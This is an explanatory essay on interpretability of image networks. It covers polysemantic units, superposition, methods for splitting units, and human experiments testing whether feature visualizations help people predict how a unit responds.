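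The problem grows when researchers try to trace how a network works. Olah and colleagues point out that a connection between two units with five meanings each could stand for 25 relationships.

### The turtle with goggles

Nguyen and colleagues found a harder case in fc6, the first fully connected layer of their network. The optimized pictures for one unit look like a blend of a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 images that activate the unit most include turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks. The top 1,000 also include bells, human faces and trucks. Even when the optimization started from an average of human faces or of automobiles, it produced what they call a "turtle with goggles".

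Several explanations are possible when one unit responds to images of turtles, divers and sharks. The unit may respond to a mixture of unrelated things, or it may represent an abstract concept such as "something underwater", which would help to recognize many classes. The clusters may also be impure, in which case using more clusters would separate the turtles from the divers and sharks. Finally, the unit may respond to a detail all the images share, such as something round.

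The search converged even from starting points as different as faces and automobiles, so impure clusters can't be the whole explanation. The description "something underwater" doesn't cover the images of bells and trucks, but those may activate the unit only weakly. A list of a unit's top 1,000 images can be misleading, as the network's "ostrich" unit shows. The validation set has only 50 images per class, so at least 950 of that unit's top 1,000 must show something other than an ostrich. Nguyen and colleagues found leopards and lizards among them. We therefore can't conclude much from the trucks in the fc6 unit's list without knowing how strongly they activate it.

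They used layer-wise relevance propagation to see which parts of the images mattered. This method divides the unit's activation among the units in the layer below according to how much each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. The resulting maps highlighted divers, sharks, turtles (including turtles on a black background), a metal bell, human heads and automobile wheels. In the four optimized pictures, the most important part was the circle that looks like goggles.

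The turtles on black are evidence against "something underwater", since those pictures show no water. The bell, heads and wheels are consistent with a shared round detail, though it is less clear how the sharks would fit. A relevance map shows where the evidence lies but not which property of that region matters, so it would highlight a wheel whether the unit responds to roundness or to wheels.

In their supplement, Nguyen and colleagues propose that the unit may be a real mixture whose main facet is the turtle with goggles, and they draw the same conclusion about many other units in fc6 and fc7. But in the main text they make the safer statement that the maps did not reveal whether these units are truly mixtures.

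### Images between two facets

One possible test is to measure the unit's activation on images that lie between two facets, such as a turtle and a wheel. If the activation stays high throughout, the two might be forms of one feature, but if it drops sharply halfway, they seem to be separate features.

This test can mislead in both directions. Suppose that a unit adds the outputs of a cat detector and a car detector, each proportional to how visible its object is. In a picture that fades from a cat into a car, where the car has a share $s$, the activation is

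$$(1-s) + s = 1$$

at every step. The unit responds to two unrelated things, yet its activation never drops. Conversely, a unit that responds only to ostriches may respond weakly to a half-faded mix of a large head and a distant flock, because the mix contains no clear ostrich. When Nguyen and colleagues started searches from such mixes, the results showed one facet or the other, although both facets were ostriches.

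Separate peaks also seem to be normal for units in late layers, since Wang and Ponce found them without selecting for polysemantic units. Two peaks in a late-layer unit are therefore weak evidence that it responds to unrelated features.

They also studied 90 recording sites in three areas of the monkey visual cortex: V1, V4 and the posterior inferotemporal cortex. For each site, they searched for a strongly activating image, showed the monkey a grid of related images around it, and drew contours of equal response, as on a map of hills. Maps from the inferotemporal cortex more often had one sharp peak with closed rings around it, while V1 maps were more often irregular, with several peaks. Each map covers only a two-dimensional sheet of images, so it would not show a second peak outside that sheet.

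One inferotemporal neuron illustrates variation within a feature. The search for its preferred image produced a reddish-pink round object, and the contour at 80 percent of the maximum response followed the color circle almost exactly. Photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast also activated the neuron, though less strongly than the best synthetic image. The ring of colors suggests that these objects vary along one continuous dimension, although they could look unrelated in a small set.

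Most contours had no such simple description. Wang and Ponce suggest that changes we can name, such as rotation, may be a small fraction of those a neuron tolerates. A neuron tuned to several features can keep responding as one of them fades, because the others remain. So a unit isn't necessarily polysemantic just because nobody can name what the images in a set have in common.

### One visible part, or different earlier units

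Covering parts of the images is a more direct test. For the fc6 unit, a researcher could measure the activation for each photograph twice, first with everything except the round part covered and then with only the round part covered. If the round part alone keeps the activation high for the turtles, bells and wheels, and covering it removes the activation, that one detail explains the unit's response to all of them. If the round part is enough for the wheels but not for the sharks, the unit responds to more than that detail. Because a cover creates new edges, the experiment should also include covers of the same size in other places.

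In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) describe a unit that responds to both toy windmills and dogs, unit 271 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. The shared feature seems to be a triangle, the shape of both a windmill's blade and a dog's ear. CLIP puts the dogs and the windmills in different groups, and most people probably would too. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the goal should be to separate images that look different or images that are different to the network. For unit 271, the first goal would separate the dogs from the windmills, while the second would keep them together.

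To find out whether two kinds of image differ to the network, one can compare the earlier units that drive a unit's response to each. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this for channel 1660 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. For each class, they calculated how much each channel in the layer below contributed to the response on average. The two sets of contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.47. The researchers call a channel polysemantic if the similarity is below 0.5, so channel 1660 only just meets the criterion, and the threshold is a choice rather than a natural boundary.

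Facets that come from different earlier units can still be variations of one feature. InceptionV1 has one pathway for left-facing dog heads and another for right-facing ones. The two pathways inhibit each other over three layers, and then a later unit responds to both orientations. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

Comparing contributions is harder for the fc6 unit because its inputs come from a convolutional layer, where the same feature at two positions activates two different units. A circle in the top left and the same circle in the center would have different contributions and could look like two features. A fair comparison would first add up each channel's contributions over all positions. If the turtles, bells and wheels still had different patterns, and no shared visible part explained them all, the case for a true mixture would be much stronger than it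 is now.

### Why a unit might combine cats and cars

Olah and colleagues found a unit in mixed4c that detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than forming a purer car detector. They call this superposition, where a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature a pattern of activity across many units. The network had already separated cars from dogs before it mixed them, so the mixture doesn't come from a failure to tell them apart.

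A small example shows how a later layer can still recover the car. Suppose that four units each detect a different dog feature, with an activation of 1 when that feature is present, and that a car gives all four an activation of 0.5. A later unit adds the four activations and subtracts 1. For a car and for a single dog feature, it computes

$$4 \times 0.5 - 1 = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - 1 = 0.$$

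If two dog features occurred together, they would also give 1, so the later unit could not distinguish them from a car. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together.

The example also shows how a diverse image set could miss superposition. Each of the four units responds to a car at half strength, so ordinary activation maximization would produce a dog. If every image had to reach 85 percent of the maximum, the set would contain no cars. A researcher would see one coherent feature in a unit that also helps to represent another.

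Superposition isn't the only explanation for polysemantic units, and the title of one article, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, distinguishes the two. Units can also be polysemantic because, as Hesse and colleagues mention, a network may have no reason to align its features with single units. Suppose that one unit computes $u_1 = A + B$ from two features and another computes $u_2 = A + 2B$. A later layer can recover both features exactly, since $B = u_2 - u_1$ and $A = 2u_1 - u_2$. There are as many units as features, so nothing is in superposition, but both units are polysemantic.

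### Splitting a unit by what drives it

If unrelated features reach a unit through different earlier units, it should be possible to split the unit by how much each earlier unit contributes. Dreyer and colleagues took the 100 test images that activated each unit most, computed the contribution of every unit in the layer below for each image, and used k-means to divide these patterns into two groups, each representing one "virtual" unit. One unit's images separated into printed letters and orcas, and another's into badgers and hot dogs with ketchup and mustard.

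To evaluate the groups, they cropped each image to the part that mattered to the unit and compared the crops with CLIP. Grouping images by contributions separated the crops better than grouping them by the layer's whole activations, in three ResNets and with two to five groups. This is probably because activations record everything in the picture. For example, one unit responds to vegetation on the horizon, but its images also contain airplanes or boats, so the images' activations differ.

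By this measure, splitting made a noticeably larger difference for a few hundred of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer, which suggests these units are more polysemantic than the rest. This count is rough because the measure would count the unit for windmills and dogs' ears as polysemantic. The method also divides every unit in two by default, which is too many groups for some units and too few for others. Of five units that Dreyer and colleagues chose at random, two seemed to have one feature, two had separated well, and one seemed to have three features.

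A virtual unit is only a group of images, so activation maximization can't be applied to it directly. Hesse and colleagues solved this by replacing channel 1660 with two new channels and removing the connections in each that mattered mainly for the other class. A third channel corrects for the connections that both new channels keep, so the network's output stays the same.

They then optimized an image for each channel. The image for the original channel mixes cauliflower with parts of a digital clock. After the split, one image shows mostly clocks, with faint cauliflower patterns remaining, and the other shows mostly cauliflower. In this case, the visualizations are consistent with the split.

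Some of that agreement follows from the method, because removing the connections that matter for cauliflower should make cauliflower fade from the picture. The measurements on photographs are stronger evidence. Across all the channels in the layer that met the criterion, a new channel's average activation was 114 or 125 percent of the original channel's on images of its own class, and −9 or −21 percent on images of the other class. If one shared detail had caused both responses, removing one class's connections should have weakened both.

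The method requires class labels and handles two classes at a time. *DUNE* needs no labels; it clusters contributions and divides a unit into subunits. Bağcı and colleagues tested it on DINOv2, a vision transformer, and compared it with sparse autoencoders and other ways of rewriting a layer as separate features. Except for the original units, every entry in the table below could use eight times as many features as the layer has units.

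| Method | Coherence of the top images | How well one concept predicts activation | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.3% |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| Matching-pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

The accuracy column shows how well DINOv2 classifies images when each method's reconstruction replaces the original activations. DUNE loses no accuracy because its subunits add up exactly to the original unit. Its lead in coherence is large, but that score compares images by the model's own internal representation, which may favor a method that groups them by internal patterns. The second measure assigns a single concept to each feature and tests it on the whole image collection, including images that activate the feature weakly. On this measure,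 DUNE is only slightly ahead of the best sparse autoencoder. In ratings of the top images by three vision-language models, DUNE came second to Semi-NMF. Semi-NMF is a linear method that rewrites the activations as sums of learned components with nonnegative weights, and it loses six points of accuracy.

Bağcı and colleagues use real images to illustrate the subunits of two DINOv2 units, one that splits into two subunits and another that splits into four. The same method could also check a diverse set of images optimized for the original unit, by computing how much each subunit contributes to the unit's activation on each image. If the cat images depended on one subunit and the car images on another, the set would agree with the split. Neither this study nor the one by Hesse and colleagues checked a diverse set this way.

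DUNE splits each unit separately, so subunits from different units may represent the same concept. In the example of the four dog units, it might find a car subunit in each without connecting them.

### Sparse autoencoders on image networks

A sparse autoencoder works on a whole layer at once, so it can represent that car as a single feature. It approximates the layer's activations $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

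where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained such autoencoders on the network's early layers. Unit 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations, and earlier researchers had suspected it was polysemantic. The autoencoder represented it mainly with three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more with a stronger penalty on active features. As the penalty grew, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose. This supports treating the two curves as separate features, but it also shows that the result depends on the penalty the researcher chooses.

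A sparse autoencoder can also split one concept into its variations. Another unit in mixed3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. Gorton's autoencoder split this unit into a general boundary detector and a detector for furry boundaries in the same orientation. These features are different, but they are much more closely related than cats and cars.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found the same kind of division in later layers. The autoencoders kept 32 features active at a time, from a set 16 times as large as the layer. In mixed4b, separate features for animals facing left and animals facing right both fed a feature in mixed4c that responds to animal faces. An autoencoder on mixed4b alone would suggest two features, but mixed4c combines them as two forms of one feature.

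Activation maximization produced abstract pictures of these features, and the pictures were hard to interpret without photographs. Bozoukov reports that the pictures agreed with the photographs "more often than not" but gives no count. The study covered mixed4e, the layer with the channel that responds to cats and cars, but its examples concern which of the layer's parallel branches hold which features and don't show how that channel divides.

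### Several descriptions for one unit

Researchers who study language models face the same problem. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half the variance in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 units in GPT-2. Polysemantic units are one possible reason, because a short explanation can't cover several unrelated features.

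In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) gave each unit five descriptions. They collected 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1 percent of a unit's activations, sampling evenly across that range to include weaker examples as well as the strongest ones. They grouped the excerpts into five clusters by meaning, and a language model described what the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster had in common.

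Five clusters are too many for a unit with one feature, so the method measures how similar the clusters' descriptions are. If all five descriptions mention units of time, as nearly all did for one unit, the unit probably has a single feature. Dissimilar descriptions suggest that a unit is polysemantic, as with one in GPT-2 XL that had previously been labeled "possibly monosemantic".

To test the descriptions, Kopf and colleagues generated new texts that fit each one and checked how often these texts activated the unit more strongly than ordinary text did. A score of 0.5 is chance. For GPT-2 XL, the best of a unit's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that produces one description per unit.

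However, choosing the best of five descriptions gives PRISM an advantage. When the team randomly swapped descriptions between units, the best of five still scored 0.65. The best of the correct descriptions scored clearly higher, but the average over all five correct descriptions was also 0.65, about the same as the earlier method's single description. PRISM finds at least one good description for many units, but some of the other four probably describe texts that activate the unit only weakly.

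Only one of the researchers checked the automatic scores against human judgment, labeling the clusters for six units without seeing the model's descriptions. That person's ratings of how polysemantic the units were correlated highly with the automatic scores. All of these tests used language models. On an image network, a score based on the meaning of descriptions would make the same mistake CLIP made with the unit for windmills and dogs' ears, because the phrases "toy windmill" and "dog" have little in common.

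*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that could help with such mistakes. After clustering what activates a unit in a language model, the system repeatedly revises each description using the unit's measured activations. The final descriptions matched the activations significantly better than those from methods that write a description once. For the windmill unit, the description "dog" would predict a strong response to dogs with floppy ears too. If the measured response were weak, the system could try "triangle" instead.

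## How sets of images mislead, and whether they help people

Two sets of images for the same unit can look quite different because the researchers used different settings. One such setting is the activation floor, which researchers chose in different ways in the studies described so far.

### Three activation floors

Cadena and colleagues set a 90 percent floor on a batch's average, while Ding and colleagues set an 85 percent floor on each image's predicted response. Stretch-and-Squeeze had no fixed floor, and its images averaged about 66 percent of the MEI's activation.

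An invented tuning curve shows how much this matters. Suppose that a unit responds to dogs' heads, and that its response depends only on the angle $\theta$ through which the head has turned, from profile at 0 degrees to full face at 90. The response is 100 for the profile, falls steadily to 70 at 45 degrees, and climbs again to 88 for the full face:

$$a(\theta) = \begin{cases} 100 - \tfrac{2}{3}\,\theta & 0 \le \theta \le 45 \\[2pt] 70 + \tfrac{2}{5}\,(\theta - 45) & 45 \le \theta \le 90 \end{cases}$$

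If every image has to reach the floor, the three percentages give three different descriptions of this unit.

| Floor | Angles admitted | Total width | What the set seems to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0° to 15° | 15° | One facet, the profile |
| 85% | 0° to 22.5° and 82.5° to 90° | 30° | Two separate facets |
| 66% | 0° to 90° | 90° | One continuous invariance |

As the floor drops, the number of facets goes from one to two and back to one, and the width grows sixfold, even though the unit stays the same.

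The result changes again if the floor applies to the average response instead of to each image. Six images at 0, 8, 16, 24, 82 and 90 degrees have an average response of 90.1, so they pass a 90 percent floor even though two of them have responses below 85. The set would show both the profile and the full face, whereas a 90 percent floor on each image would allow only the profile.

A percentage floor also depends on the maximum it is measured against. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, found that optimized images for InceptionV1 channels almost always produced about ten times the activation of the most activating photographs. For such a channel, even a floor at 66 percent of the optimized maximum would exclude every photograph in the collection. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023),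 in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, set the floor at the activation of the strongest photograph. For a channel with a tenfold gap, that is roughly 10 percent of the optimized maximum, so their rule can be far more permissive than the other three.

For output units, even the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to the activation of every class unit leaves a classifier's predicted probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between classes. But if an image's activation was 6.6 and the MEI's was 10, they become 16.6 and 20, and the image's share of the MEI's activation rises from 66 to 83 percent. The 66 percent figure for Stretch-and-Squeeze comes from output units, so it is easier to interpret how its images rank among photographs. Most of them would fall in the top 0.1 percent.

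### Why a set is not a census

Researchers choose the number of images in a set before the search begins, so that number doesn't estimate how many facets the unit has. If a facet is missing from the set, that is also weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to it. Suppose 5 percent of random starts lead to a certain facet. Ten independent searches would have a $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent, chance of missing it, and it would take 59 searches to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. A diversity term may improve these odds, but nobody knows by how much for a given unit. If even the best image of a facet falls below the activation floor, that facet can't appear however long the search runs.

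When a facet does appear, some of its content may come from the method. A diversity term can add decorations, and a generator or a model of natural images can fill in detail that the unit ignores. The standard recipe also shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random between steps, and Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) got substantially different pictures when they switched these changes off in *Don't trust your eyes*. For some of their illustrations, they chose by eye when to stop the optimization, and they noted that there is no principled way to choose.

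Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimization once an image activated the channel about as strongly as the best photographs did. The resulting images had little color contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. The clear pictures people usually see therefore activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so it is unclear whether they help people understand how the unit responds to photographs.

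### Predicting which photograph activates a channel

Borowski and colleagues tested this in a laboratory. Participants saw two photographs, one that strongly activated an InceptionV1 channel and one from the low end of its activation range, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly. In two conditions, the screen also showed nine reference images that strongly activated the channel and nine that gave its lowest activations. These references were optimized images in one condition and other photographs in the other. A third condition had no references. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

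Ten people familiar with convolutional networks did this for 45 channels. They were right 82 percent of the time with optimized images, 92 percent with photographs, and close to chance without references. Their correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs, which the team had included as a simple baseline.

The team made the nine images with the recipe from *Feature Visualization*, adding its diversity term whenever they showed more than one optimized image. The experiment therefore tested sets made with a Gram-matrix term.

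A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, participants were right 64 percent of the time for optimized images and 73 percent for photographs. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy rose 8 points to 72 percent for optimized images and 18 points to 91 percent for photographs. These gains can't be attributed to diversity alone, because the full display also added the weak images. A clean test would compare nine optimized images made with the diversity term to nine made without it.

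Some evidence suggests that variety can confuse people. For one channel, only four of ten participants answered correctly with the optimized images, while nine did with photographs. Borowski and colleagues suspected that the optimized images were too diverse for people to see what they had in common. For another channel, the photographs were the varied set, and they led to four correct answers, compared with nine for the optimized images. Ten answers per channel are too few to be conclusive, but these cases suggest that a set of images that covers a unit's responses better may be harder to summarize.

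Participants who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't. Channels that the researchers had picked for their clear pictures were at most slightly easier than random ones.

The photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs. A participant could match two pictures by their general appearance without working out what the channel responds to. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural images. That justifies the choice of test, but it doesn't show whether participants identified the right feature.

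### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later tested this directly. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering 16 percent of the picture. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. If optimized images isolate the cause of a response, as their supporters hope, they should be especially useful for this task.

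The team tested 18 InceptionV1 channels online, with 50 participants in each of five conditions. As before, the optimized references were nine images made with the diversity term. Participants who saw them answered correctly about 67 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those who saw no references. Photographs gave practically the same result as the optimized images, even when they were blurred everywhere except at the most important patch.

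Two simple rules that use no information about the channel did nearly as well. Choosing the copy whose main object was less covered was right 63 percent of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square hid the area with less contrast. The first two authors, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness can't explain the low scores.

In the same study, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the laboratory task online with 260 people and again found a large advantage for photographs. The table compares the results for full sets of references.

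| Task | Photographs | Diverse optimized images | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the strong photograph, first laboratory group | 92% | 82% | near 50% |
| Choosing the strong photograph, second laboratory group | 91% | 72% | not tested |
| Choosing the strong photograph, online | 84% | 65% | not tested |
| Choosing the less affected copy, online | 66–67% | 67% | 60% |

The advantage of photographs disappears when people have to say which part of an image matters. This fits the suspicion that general resemblance helped them in the first task. But the covering task may be too coarse to distinguish the methods, because a large square often hides several features at once, and scores were higher when the two copies of an image differed more in activation.

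### More networks and harder questions

The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues extended the first task to 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. In the convolutional networks, a unit again meant a whole channel. The study mainly tested whether larger or newer networks have units that are easier to understand, and found that they do not.

The study also addressed a weakness of the earlier experiments, which used settings that researchers had tuned for InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues found that no fixed weight for the diversity term suited all networks, and that the best weight could differ even between two units in one layer. For each unit, they looked for the largest weight at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. They raised the weight tenfold at a time until the images no longer did so, then narrowed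 it down in six further steps. Each step took between two and 90 minutes on one graphics card.

Even with this tuning, the optimized images helped people less than photographs did in all seven networks where the team tested both. The team had no method they trusted for making optimized images for the other two networks, which were vision transformers. People answered about 80 percent of questions correctly with photographs. Their confident answers were more often correct for almost all networks when they saw photographs, but for at most two networks when they saw optimized images.

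The scores fell sharply when the test photographs were less extreme. For two of the networks, the team chose test photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, with a matching change at the low end. Performance dropped nearly to chance with optimized images and also fell a good deal with photographs. In a collection of 1.3 million photographs, about 13,000 lie above the 99th percentile, though the team calls the change small. People evidently learn little from images at the extreme end about the many photographs that activate a unit fairly strongly.

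These less extreme photographs could belong to a different facet from the references. Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the activations formed separate groups and found a single smooth distribution. This does not rule out separate facets, because two facets can produce overlapping ranges of activation, just as the heights of two groups of people can form one smooth curve.

These experiments are evidence against a handful of diverse images being enough for a person to predict a unit's behavior. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of set, because all of them used the Gram-matrix approach and optimized whole channels. None tested images started from cluster averages or sets that maximize the smallest distance. The 2025 recognition test of stretched images used another method, but its participants had to name an object rather than predict a response.

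### Different paths through the network

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the network may process optimized images and photographs differently, which could explain why optimized images help less. They first built a network that does this by design. They took a unit that responds to feathers and one that responds to donuts, and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from optimized images. A new unit passes on the feather response for photographs and the donut response for everything else. Its optimized image is a donut, although it never responds to donuts in photographs.

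Doing this to every unit in InceptionV1's last layer lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. A diversity term would presumably not expose the trick, because the search would return varied images of donuts as long as the classifier classifies them as synthetic.

Nobody expects an ordinary network to contain such a circuit, so the team also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. They made ten optimized images for each of ten class units. In every layer, they compared the activations for these images with those for photographs, using a rank correlation, which measures how similar the order of a layer's activations is for two images. They scaled the result so that two photographs score 1 on average if they belong to the same class and 0 if they don't.

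The optimized images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, where an optimized cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as it resembled photographs of airplanes or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the low scores. Except in the last few layers, photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes resembled others of their own kind more than the optimized images resembled photographs.

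Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". Their measurements show that networks process optimized and natural images very differently, but the conclusion goes somewhat further than the measurements support. An optimized image often repeats one part of an object and has no natural background, so its activations will differ from a natural image's in many units irrelevant to the class. Comparing only the activations that contribute to the class unit's response would be more informative.

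The comparison also ignores facets. A close-up of apples and a storefront are both grocery store photographs, but even these may share little in the middle layers. An optimized storefront should be compared with photographs of storefronts. This would be easy for sets that start from clusters, because each image comes with its own group of photographs.

Showing several images doesn't solve the problem by itself, because extra images don't help if they also take unusual paths through the network. The study already used ten per class, apparently optimized one at a time without a diversity term. A diversity term doesn't reward images for being processed like photographs, and could make their processing even less similar. Adding real photographs does help, because they take the natural path by definition.

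### What the theorem rules out

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone could conclude from a perfect visualization. If we knew which images activate a unit most and least, and the exact activation for each, how well could we predict the unit's activation for another image?

If a unit's activations run from 0 to 100, always guessing the midpoint, 50, is never wrong by more than 50. According to the theorem, no prediction method can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For any unit, and any rule that turns its two extreme images into predictions, there is another possible unit with the same extreme images for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

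The proof uses two units and a line of images ordered from least to most activating. One unit's activation stays at 0 until halfway and then climbs to 100. The other's climbs from 0 to 100 by halfway and stays there. The units have the same activations at both ends, but at the midpoint one gives 0 and the other 100, so any single prediction for that image is wrong by at least 50 for one of them. Neural networks can compute both functions exactly, so knowing that the unit belongs to a network doesn't reduce this worst-case error.

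This argument also applies to a set of ten images. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two functions can share five or ten peaks and still behave very differently close to them. The same holds for the most activating photographs, so the theorem applies to natural images even though they pass the test of processing paths.

More images do help if we know how quickly the activation can change. Let $L$ be the largest possible change in activation per unit of distance between images. Then an image $x_i$ with a measured activation guarantees that

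$$a(x) \ge a(x_i) - L\, d(x, x_i)$$

for every other image $x$, where $d$ is the distance between the two. Each image in the set now tells us something about its surroundings, and a diverse set covers more ground than ten near-copies. But a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and ten small neighborhoods cover very little of a space that size. For most networks, the best known $L$ would also be too large to make the neighborhoods useful.

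The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't contradict people's 82 percent score. Real units may be much better behaved than the constructed ones, and the test photographs came from the extremes. There is a little evidence that some units are easier to understand than others in a way that fits the theory. Geirhos and colleagues started optimization from photographs for 84 InceptionV1 units and measured how much the gradient's direction changed between steps. People tended to understand units better when these changes were smaller at the start, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The relation faded when later steps were included, and another measure of straightness showed no relation.

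### Checking a set

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods, including photographs. *Feature Visualization* gave similar advice about photographs. But showing people both kinds of image may not be enough. In the covering experiment, a group that saw five photographs and four optimized images together did no better than the groups that saw only one kind.

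It is more useful to form a hypothesis from the optimized images and test it on photographs. A researcher can write down what the optimized set suggests, such as "fur of any color, with or without eyes", and then predict how the unit will respond to photographs that weren't used to make the set. These should include moderately activating photographs and near misses, such as a smooth toy dog, because the 2023 experiment showed that success at the extremes guarantees little. The researcher should also compare the accuracy of the predictions with chance. With 20 pairs of photographs, someone guessing will get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time.

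New synthetic images are a stricter test because a researcher can design them to separate two explanations. Ding and colleagues did this when they made images from their description of mouse neurons and tested them in the animals.

Repeating the synthesis with different settings shows which features depend on them. The random start, the number of images, the weight of the diversity term, the layer used to measure distance and the generator are all worth changing, preferably one at a time. If a car appears with only one of several generators, it probably came from that generator. Agreement across settings is weaker evidence when the settings share a bias, as two generators trained on the same photographs might.

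The same applies to the floor. For the invented dog unit, a set made with a 90 percent floor shows only profiles, and a set made with a 66 percent floor shows a smooth turn of the head. Making both sets and printing each image's activation beside it would reveal the dip at 45 degrees, which neither set shows alone.
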